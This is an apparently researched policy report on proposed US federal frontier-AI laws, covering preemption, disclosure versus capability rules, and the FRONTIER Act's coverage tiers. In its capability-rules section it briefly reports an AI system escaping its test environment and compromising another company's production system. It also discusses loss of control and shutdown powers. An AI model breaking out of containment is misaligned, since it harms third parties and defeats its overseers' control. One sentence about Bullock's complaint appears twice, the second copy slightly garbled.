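# What a preemptive federal AI law could look like: capability-based and transparency-first designs

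## What a preemptive federal AI law is and where Congress stands

A preemptive federal AI law would be an act of Congress that sets national rules for artificial intelligence and displaces, or preempts, some state laws on the same subject. In early December 2026 the United States had no such law. There were competing bills and outlines in the House, a voluntary accord between the president and the largest AI companies, and a growing number of state laws that the bills would override to different degrees.

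Much of the legislation concerns frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models, which a handful of companies build. Drafters usually identify them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The typical legal threshold is 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the leading bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, counts compute from both the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore cross the threshold by continuing to train an older model that began below it.

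Two federal bodies come up throughout the debate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, publishes technical standards and voluntary guidance, including a risk management framework for AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, tests advanced models.

Three states already have frontier-safety laws. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act likewise requires them to write safety protocols and report incidents. Illinois's legislature passed SB 315, a closely related law, shortly before the first large House draft appeared in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

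### How preemption works

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails where it conflicts with state law. In express preemption, Congress writes a clause that names or describes the state laws that must give way. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act is one such clause. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the sponsors were targeting. Section 9 also contains savings clauses, which list what it does not preempt, such as laws protecting minors and rules for a state's own purchases of AI.

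Conflict preemption applies even if a federal statute has no preemption clause. Courts find it when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. For example, if a federal statute barred a developer from publishing details of a model theft during an investigation, and a state law required publication within ten days, the state deadline would not apply to that incident, but the rest of the state law would stand. Some opponents of broad preemption think conflict preemption is enough. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued at a December panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let conflict preemption resolve direct disagreements, as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

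An express preemption clause can set a floor or a ceiling. Suppose a federal rule gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while one state requires a report within three days and another allows 30. A floor would preempt only the 30-day rule, so a company operating in both states would still have to report within three days in the first. A ceiling would preempt both state rules, making the deadline 15 days everywhere.

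A 2026 Utah bill, HB 286, would have required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety plan, report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and publish a child-protection plan for popular chatbots that minors were likely to use. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes that the three areas in Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act were the core of that bill. If the FRONTIER Act had become law and Utah had then enacted HB 286, the federal law would probably have preempted the safety plan and incident reporting requirements but not the child-protection plan, because its savings clause covers minors. Under a federal floor, the safety plan requirement could also survive if it protected people better than the federal rule did. It is still unsettled who would make that comparison and how.

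A president cannot produce either result by executive order. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, while an executive order instructs the executive branch. The president can tell the Justice Department to sue states, or tell agencies to attach conditions to grants where Congress allows it, but a state law stays in force until a court blocks it or the state changes it. Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, within powers Congress has given them. The Federal Trade Commission's power to do this for AI is disputed. In July 2026 it sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's AI Act, and EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*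 (2026).

Pressure from Washington can change state law even without preemption. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a narrower, notice-based law before any court had ruled on the suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Utah's HB 286 cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after a White House office wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

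### Two designs for the federal rules

Preemption settles whose rules apply. What the federal rules should contain is a separate question, and most proposals lean towards one of two designs.

A capability-based law sets a developer's duties according to what its model can do. For instance, if testing showed that a model could materially help someone build a biological weapon, the developer would have to put specified safeguards in place before releasing it.

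A transparency-first law requires developers to publish how they assess and manage severe risks, and to report safety incidents. It does not set how safe a model must be, though Congress could add binding standards later, after reviewing the disclosures.

Real drafts mix the two designs. Most duties in the FRONTIER Act are to document, publish and report, and they depend on a developer's training compute, revenue and spending. But the bill goes beyond transparency for the very largest developers, who would also have to hire a federally licensed assessor to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Press accounts sometimes blur how the bill assigns duties. For example, Saxena (2026) wrote in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that it would set obligations according to what a system can do, which fits the bill's definition of catastrophic risk better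 than its rule on coverage.

### Federal action since July 2025

The rest of this report refers often to two House members. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer engineer, chairs the House Task Force on AI. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee.

- 1 July 2025: The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget reconciliation bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language by November, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.
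- 11 December 2025: President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off states with "onerous" ones from part of a federal broadband grant programme.
- 20 March 2026: The White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It also called on Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs and respect intellectual property.
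- 4 June 2026: Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.
- 23 July 2026: The same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which took up the frontier-safety part of the June draft. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presented it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules.
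- 29 September 2026: Trump signed an accord on AI with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. It is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).
- 3 November 2026: Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. Their majorities, which take office in January, stand at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate, by the count in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).
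- 19 November 2026: Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that replaces the July clause with floor preemption. On the same day Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Utah Republican, outlined a separate SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs called "a floor – not a ceiling" in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

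Each of these proposals would displace less state law than the one before it. The 2025 moratorium would have frozen state AI laws in general for ten years. The June draft would have preempted state laws on how companies develop models, for three years. The July bill's preemption covered only the catastrophic-risk subjects that the bill itself regulated, and the November revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal law.

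Opposition explains at least part of this. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, and safety groups also attacked it. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says she and Obernolte rewrote the bill in response to feedback from groups such as Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy organisation that objected to the June text and now supports the bill.

The White House has not clearly moved in the same direction. Its March framework still proposes a light national standard, and AP reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry.

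### Where the bills stand

The June draft never went to a vote as a single bill. It covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula, teacher training and workforce programmes, so as many as eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction over it. Saxena reports that it was split into 11 bills, each sent to the committee responsible for its subject. In July, the House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it. Saxena gives 11 as both the total number of bills and the number that committee approved, so it is unclear how many, if any, went to other committees. None of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

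The FRONTIER Act took a separate path. The Speaker referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, for the parts within its jurisdiction, to the Science Committee. The bill-tracking service LegiScan lists no other action since introduction (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Three members from each party sponsored the bill at the start, and it had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

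Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November, and that the pieces could then be recombined into one bill for a floor vote in December. Neither appears to have happened. AP's 4 December survey reports no hearing or vote on the bill, and no agreement among lawmakers on whether federal rules should preempt state ones. The AI legislation that is moving in December concerns chip exports. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott has cleared the way for three bills restricting sales to China to be added to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

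Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. This is one reason the November texts matter more than the July one. Trahan may press ahead with the revision without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes when Politico reported on them in November, according to Lau and colleagues. Besides the floor, the new version would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released draft text of their bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 2 December, in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Senator Mark Warner has a separate proposal of the same name, under which NIST would lead model testing.

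According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has privately given members of Congress a draft bill that would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and would require the government to go to a federal judge to block a model. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligent AI and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu wants developers to keep a working way to shut down their systems.

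A bipartisan text has the best chance in the next Congress, whichever of these leads. Ending a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, so the Democrats, with 56, need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. A floor may be easier to pass through a Democratic House than a ceiling, but it would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

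Disputes over which committees handle AI could also slow legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, has not ruled out a select committee on AI, and some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills.

### The choices a drafter faces

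It makes sense to leave preemption until late in the drafting, even though it dominates the politics. Nobody can judge how much state law a federal statute ought to displace before knowing what the statute itself requires. Someone writing a bill from a blank page, or marking up one of the drafts above, would meet the decisions in roughly this order:

1. Whether duties should follow from what a model can do, from a general requirement to disclose, or from some mixture.
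2. Which developers and models the law covers, and whether compute, revenue, spending or something else decides it.
3. What developers must publish, what they must report to the government, and how quickly.
4. Whether a company that follows NIST's risk management framework should get legal protection in return.
5. Who tests models for dangerous capabilities and checks what developers claim about them.
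6. What the penalties are, and whether an official may order a developer to fix or suspend a model.
7. Whether to displace state law at all and, if so, with a floor or a ceiling.
8. How to word the preemption clause, including its savings clauses and any expiry date.
9. Whether the same statute should pay for computing power that researchers can share, and how to keep its rules from favouring one way of building models.

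## Choosing between capability rules and disclosure rules

The choice between capability rules and disclosure rules determines what the law does when a developer finds that its model is dangerous. Suppose a company's tests show that a new model can guide a novice through making a lethal pathogen, and the company releases it behind a filter that its engineers consider weak. A capability rule would prohibit the release, while a pure disclosure law would allow it as long as the company had published its safety plan, followed it and reported the test results honestly.

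Most people in the 2026 debate want both designs, but they disagree about which to enact first and how much to trust developers in the meantime.

### The case for disclosure first

Two documents from mid-2025 set out this position. In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that put duties on developers, computing providers and auditors, and commissioned an expert report to guide later laws. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, treated transparency as key to better research on frontier safety and proposed that independent experts test models. A month later Anthropic published its Frontier Model Transparency Framework, a template for state, federal or international legislation. It applied only to the largest developers and asked them mainly to disclose their safety practices. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the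 Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, covers both documents.

The main reason to start with disclosure is that nobody knows enough yet to write good safety standards. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) went line by line through OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law and found no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and no agreed evaluation methods even for cyber, chemical, biological or nuclear capability. The government is also poorly placed to catch up quickly. CAISI's appropriation was $15 million a year when the June draft proposed raising it to $100 million, according to an FAQ from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

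Disclosure rules are also easy to set up, and mistakes in them do limited damage. The leading developers already publish safety frameworks and model reports that a drafter can use as templates, and Khan calls transparency the part of OpenAI's proposal that Congress could set up fastest. A badly chosen reporting field wastes some staff time, while a badly chosen capability threshold could keep a harmless model off the market or allow a dangerous one onto it.

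CSIS compared nine frameworks: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the company commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, and Anthropic's proposal. All nine call for developers to write and publish a safety protocol, assess risks and reduce them. The more demanding state bills failed, while those closer to existing industry practice became law. These outcomes are good evidence of what can pass, but they are of little help to a drafter in judging what reduces risk.

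Finally, disclosure should produce the evidence that later rules need. Representative Sara Jacobs made this argument in March 2026 for a separate disclosure bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, calling transparency "the first step toward detecting and addressing potential harms" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). If developers publish how they test for biological risk and report what goes wrong, regulators can compare methods and eventually require the ones that work.

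Critics reply that publishing a plan does not make it adequate. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI, gives the clearest example. About five months after California's SB 53 took effect, xAI was complying with it by publishing a framework that described its safety practices in cursory, general terms. California has no realistic way to make xAI match the detail that its competitors provide. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues more broadly that all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways round them over the past two years, and that no outside standard stopped them.

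Supporters of disclosure have a partial answer, which is that a federal agency can set minimum standards for the documents. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks. It would also require large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, turning a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But a developer could still weaken its framework if it published a justification within 30 days. Only the regulations would limit how weak the framework could become, so the law's effect would depend heavily on how strict the Under Secretary made them.

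Another risk is that Congress starts with disclosure rules and never goes beyond them. It rarely passes technology laws, and state legislatures might be unable to fill the gap if the same statute had preempted them. Bullock worries that a law with broad preemption could lock in the rules of 2026 while models keep improving. Congress could also have limited evidence to act on, because the Under Secretary's annual report on safety incidents under the FRONTIER Act would contain only anonymised, aggregated information. Drafters who want further requirements should probably provide for them in the first law, either by authorising an agency to turn good practice into binding standards or by setting a date when specific duties begin.

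The case for disclosure alone was stronger in mid-2025 than it is now. No American frontier-safety law was in force then, so even basic publication duties would have given regulators new information. Since then, California's law has taken effect, and New York and Illinois have passed theirs. A federal disclosure law would still add national rulemaking and expertise, which Bullock considers its main benefit, but it would add much less new information than it would have in 2025.

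### The case for narrow capability rules

The argument for capability rules is that Congress should impose strong duties to address a short list of dangers and leave the rest alone. States and existing law can deal with many harms from AI, such as fraud or discrimination, but a few dangers cross state lines and require knowledge that only the federal government has. Testing a model for nuclear risk, for instance, may take classified information and secure facilities that no state agency has. ARI lists cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and would leave states free to legislate on everything else.

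Events in 2026 strengthened this argument. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across the major operating systems on its own. The White House briefly considered requiring a government review before release, but its June executive order made the reviews voluntary. Then, on 12 June, the government used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from Mythos and a related model, Fable 5. Bullock writes that this in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable from the public altogether. According to ARI, the administration also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6.

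The government therefore already acts on what models can do, but without published criteria or a hearing for the company. Bullock argues that this is less effective and less legitimate than a statute would be. Leaving capability rules out of the law may not keep the government from restricting models, because officials could still do so under laws written for other purposes.

Several bills would put federal testing at the centre, with very different scope.

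- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would set up a testing programme with red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and third-party evaluations. The Energy Secretary would use the results to develop a permanent evaluation framework. Briefly's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* notes that it covers civil liberties and public safety as well as national security, so it is broader than a pure national security bill.
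- Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would make developers give the National Security Agency a frontier model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run it. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reports that incident reporting would stay voluntary, so the bill is demanding about testing and light on disclosure.
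- The ATOMIC Act, from Jacobs and Maloy, deals with a single kind of danger. The Energy Department's national laboratories would test advanced systems for nuclear risks, such as generating sensitive nuclear information, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026).
- The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act tracks one ability, which is how well models can do AI research on their own. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* points out that companies use their most advanced systems internally before the public sees them.

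Capability rules need reliable tests, and some of these dangers don't have one. If a law prohibits releasing a model that could escape its developer's control, someone has to decide whether a particular model could. Testers might disagree, which would give the developer a strong case in court. Khan observes that a narrow mandate should be easier to run because it covers fewer risks, but that of the four areas OpenAI names, loss of control and recursive self-improvement are the two with no accepted measurement.

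One reply is to start with the dangers the government understands best, as the ATOMIC Act does, and add others as the tests improve. Another is to state the goal in the statute but not the methods. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing outside assessors instead of writing technical standards into law. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, adds that licensing would draw money and talent into a field that now depends on a few small groups. Both replies are reasonable, but under either one, a capability rule passed in 2027 might impose no requirements on loss of control for years.

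Capability rules also give developers a reason not to test thoroughly if their duties begin only when tests reveal a dangerous ability. The law therefore has to compel testing, or have outsiders do it, and require developers to report the results. A rule that applies only at release would also miss harm during development. Whitesides' office describes a case in which an AI system broke out of its test environment and compromised another company's production system.

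A workable capability rule needs substantial disclosure. Disclosure laws also depend partly on capability thresholds, because the safety frameworks they require usually include thresholds that developers choose for themselves. The useful question for a drafter is therefore who sets the threshold and who checks whether a model has crossed it.

### Who favours which design

The White House has resisted binding duties of either kind, including the disclosure duties in Utah's HB 286. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes the White House as sceptical of any approach that places strict requirements on companies. Yet the administration has restricted particular models when their abilities alarmed it, which goes further than any disclosure law. CSIS concludes that the administration's deregulatory stance is firm but reaches its limits when a model's abilities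 exceed what the voluntary arrangements can handle.

The leading developers have moved beyond disclosure, to different extents. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would copy the state transparency laws into federal law and add a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release. Khan points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. That proposal is a large change from Anthropic's 2025 one, but the draft bill the company has since shown to members of Congress would make the government go to a judge before doing so.

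Trade groups care more about uniformity than about either design. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, welcomed the White House framework in March and warned that an "overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk" could face legal challenge, according to Broadband Breakfast. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the June draft.

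ARI wants the most demanding regime of the policy groups discussed here. It asks for mandatory government-set standards, testing before release, and a defined procedure for pausing or prohibiting a model. The government would do the checking at first because no independent market for it exists yet. The group opposes preempting state frontier laws unless a federal law meets all of ARI's conditions.

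Bullock is closer to the middle. He approves of California's light touch and considers the June draft the best federal framework up to that point, but thinks its broad preemption would have made it harmful overall. He also objected that the draft let auditors judge a developer's safeguards without making clear what would happen if the safeguards were inadequate.

ullock's other complaint was that the draft let auditors judge a developer's safeguards without making clear what followed if they were inadequate.

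CSIS recommends that Congress build on what the states have tried. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed private verifiers, opposes writing detailed rules or a single testing method into law. It wants one public standard, with competing organisations checking compliance, which is roughly how the FRONTIER Act treats the largest developers. There is also some common ground in Congress. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party audits.

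### How the FRONTIER Act combines the two

The FRONTIER Act would put more duties on larger developers. Any developer above the compute threshold would have to publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the government about serious incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check that they were following it. These are mainly disclosure duties. The framework would have to explain how the developer decides that a model has a dangerous capability, but the developer would set that capability threshold itself.

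Very large developers would face a substantive test. At least every six months, a federally licensed private body called an independent verification organisation (IVO) would judge whether their safeguards achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

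The definition contains no formula, but the natural reading is a comparison of expected values. A model passes if its anticipated benefits exceed the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the harm it would do. If the anticipated benefits are $50 billion and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the model passes as long as the probability is below 5%. If its successor's anticipated benefits are $200 billion, the limit rises to 20%.

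The test therefore sets no ceiling on risk. It allows more danger the more useful a model is, and the most capable models are likely to be both very useful and very dangerous. It also compares total benefit with total risk, so a model that passes with a 4% chance of catastrophe would pass even without a $10 million safeguard that could cut the chance to 1%. Every kind of anticipated benefit seems to count, but the only harms that count are those within the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. The people who benefit may not be the people at risk, and the bill gives no method for weighing deaths against revenue or medical advances.

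A test that weighs a model's risks against its benefits still has advantages. A zero-risk standard would rule out every powerful model, and a flat ban on a capability such as finding software flaws would also take it away from the people who fix them. The test can also stay the same as methods improve. But an IVO would have to forecast a model's economic and scientific value, which is outside safety experts' usual work, and an optimistic forecast could let a model with weak safeguards pass.

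A drafter has at least two alternatives. The law could cap the probability of catastrophe whatever the benefits, although nobody can yet estimate such probabilities with much confidence. Or it could require every feasible safeguard, as federal workplace law does for toxic substances. That rule would cover the cheap safeguard in the example above without a forecast of benefits, though the parties would argue about what was feasible. Congress could also require feasible safeguards first and then ask whether the remaining risk was worth taking.

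The test matters only if failing it has consequences. The July bill would fine a very large developer for refusing access or missing reports, but it does not expressly require the developer to carry out an IVO's recommendations. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules might supply the missing requirement. Fathom, which supports the bill, has asked for more tools to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

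### The main packages compared

Two unrelated proposals share the name SAFE AI Act. The one from Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer covers AI safety broadly. Warner's bill, in which SAFE stands for Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation, deals with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). His plan for testing frontier models is in the Secure A.I. Development Act.

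Congress could also make something other than capability or disclosure rules its main tool. Senator Marsha Blackburn's bill would place a duty of care on AI developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. Crowell & Moring report that Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a system shut down after certain catastrophic incidents.

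The table lists headline provisions only, so a dash does not rule out a clause elsewhere in a bill.

| Package | Trigger | Disclosure | Testing | Power to stop a model | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Frontier training plus high revenue | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports | Licensed verifiers | No clear consequence for weak safeguards | Three-year block on state laws regulating model development |
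| FRONTIER Act (July) | Compute, then revenue and AI spending | Model and incident reports; frameworks from large developers | Yearly audit; licensed verifiers for the largest | Commerce Secretary, if catastrophic risk is imminent | Ceiling on three catastrophic-risk subjects, with no expiry; a floor in the November revision |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (Warner) | Release of a frontier model | Registration; voluntary incident reports | National Security Agency, before release | Daily fines while a non-compliant model stays available | – |
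| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Advanced systems going to market | – | Federal red-teaming and third-party evaluation | Proposed approval framework | – |
| ATOMIC Act (Jacobs, Maloy) | Most advanced systems | – | Energy Department, nuclear risks only | – | – |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu) | Certain catastrophic incidents | – | – | Homeland Security Secretary | – |
| OpenAI blueprint | Severe risks from frontier models | Frameworks and model reports | CAISI, before release; yearly audit | None for the evaluator | Overrides state rules on the same risks |
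| Anthropic framework (June) | Failed government tests | – | Aviation-style testing regime | Government may block or reverse a release | Overrides some state laws, in its later draft bill |

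## Deciding which developers and models the law covers

A frontier AI law needs a rule for who has to obey it. The rule should cover companies whose models could cause a catastrophe and leave out ordinary businesses, universities and small start-ups. It also has to be clear enough that a company can work out before training a model whether the law will apply. Drafters have four main triggers to choose from:

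- **Training compute.** A company can estimate it in advance, and an inspector can check it against chip purchases and cloud bills. It says little about how well the company used the chips.
- **Revenue.** Accountants already measure it, and it shows roughly who can afford to comply. A company can have large sales and harmless models, or dangerous models and no sales.
- **Development spending.** This picks out heavily funded labs that sell very little, but it is harder to define than revenue.
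- **Measured capability.** Test results come closest to what the law is about. They arrive only once a model exists, though, and they depend on who runs the tests and how hard they try.

A law that combines model criteria (compute and capability) with company criteria (revenue and spending), as the FRONTIER Act does, has to specify which companies have duties and which of their models those duties apply to.

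### Counting training compute

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 35% utilisation because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. The cluster performs 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second, so it would pass the usual legal threshold of 10^26 operations in about 2.9 million seconds, or 33 days. With 10,000 chips it would take 11 months.

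The FRONTIER Act's total includes the operations used for fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, and for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the base model and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the bill covers the model even though neither stage reaches the threshold alone. Without this rule, a developer could avoid the law by shifting work from the first stage to later ones.

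The rule has some odd results. If a company starts with the same 8 × 10^25-operation model and adds 10^24 operations of training every month, the 21st update pushes the total over the threshold, even if that update barely changes the model.

It can also be hard to tell when coverage begins. A frontier developer is one that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. A company that plans 1.1 × 10^26 operations from the outset presumably qualifies on the first day of training. If it instead trains and releases a base model, then decides months later to continue training, it presumably qualifies only at that later point. Regulators might therefore need to see training plans as well as compute totals.

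The bill also doesn't say which operations count toward the threshold. Developers often use an older model to write training material for a new one. If writing the material takes 2 × 10^25 operations and training on it takes 9 × 10^25, the new model is over the threshold only if the operations used for writing count. Failed runs and small experiments raise the same question. Congress or the Under Secretary could settle this with a short list of the operations to include.

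### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The definitions in the bill's text, which Rep. Lori Trahan's office published, work as follows:

- A **frontier developer** has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. There is no revenue or spending test.
- A **large frontier developer** also has gross revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A **very large frontier developer** has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

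The revenue and spending figures are totals for the previous 36 months and include affiliates. The bill reapplies the test on the first day of each month. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it. Four hypothetical developers show how the tests combine.

| Developer | Most compute used on one model | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
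| Research lab with almost no customers | 3 × 10^26 | $20 million | $4 billion | Frontier |
| AI subsidiary of a retail group | 1.5 × 10^26 | $200 billion, including the group | $3 billion | Large |
| Leading chatbot company | 10^27 | $60 billion | $50 billion | Very large |
| Unusually efficient developer | 7 × 10^25 | $12 billion | $11 billion | None |

The research lab has spent four times what the large tier requires, but it stays in the lowest tier because the large tier requires meeting both tests and the lab's revenue is under $50 million. It would have to publish reports on its models and report incidents, but not write a safety framework or hire an auditor. If it started earning $5 million a month, it would move up after the seventh month, assuming none of its earlier revenue had dropped out of the 36-month window.

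This seems to me the weakest part of the tier system.

A lab that uses its models mainly for its own AI research may have few customers and still be building something very dangerous. The revenue test also gives such a lab a small reason to delay sales. Drafters usually include revenue tests to protect companies that can't afford compliance, but a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an audit. Congress could drop the revenue test from the large tier. Changing "both" to "either" would be a worse fix, because the law would then cover a software company with $60 million in sales that had trained a single model past the threshold.

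Earlier drafts treated such labs even more lightly. The June draft covered only frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, so the research lab would have had no obligations. The California, New York and Illinois laws apply a revenue test only to large developers. The June draft set the threshold for its large tier at $500 million a year, which Hendrix expected to cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Utah's HB 286 used the same figure. The July bill's $50 million over 36 months is less than $17 million a year, so the bill excludes smaller companies mainly through its spending test.

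The retail subsidiary, by contrast, belongs to a group whose revenue is 40 times the threshold for the very large tier. Most of that revenue comes from selling groceries, and the spending test keeps the subsidiary in the middle tier.

The efficient developer meets both financial tests for the top tier but has no duties, because it has never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Another 3.1 × 10^25 operations would subject it to every duty. Any threshold creates a jump in duties, but this one is large because developers must pass the compute test to enter any tier.

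The definition of development spending needs tightening. It includes money "paid or incurred" for AI development, training, security and evaluation, however the company accounts for it, so a company can't hide the cost of a training run by spreading it over several years of accounts. It is less clear how to treat a data centre that serves customers by day and trains models at night, or computing that a cloud provider gives a start-up in return for shares.

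The definition of an affiliate appears to contain a drafting error. It covers entities that control one another "through an intermediary" but omits the usual words about direct control. Under a literal reading, a retail group that owned an AI lab outright might not be its affiliate, in which case the group's revenue and spending would not count. The bill also numbers its definitions but refers to them elsewhere by letter. A court would probably work out what Congress meant, but the sponsors could fix both problems in a few lines.

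### Fine-tuning another company's model

Many companies build products on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Suppose a ten-person firm downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, then uses 10^21 operations to fine-tune it on legal contracts. One chip of the kind in the earlier example could do the fine-tuning in 33 days. The law would need to make clear whether the firm has become a frontier developer.

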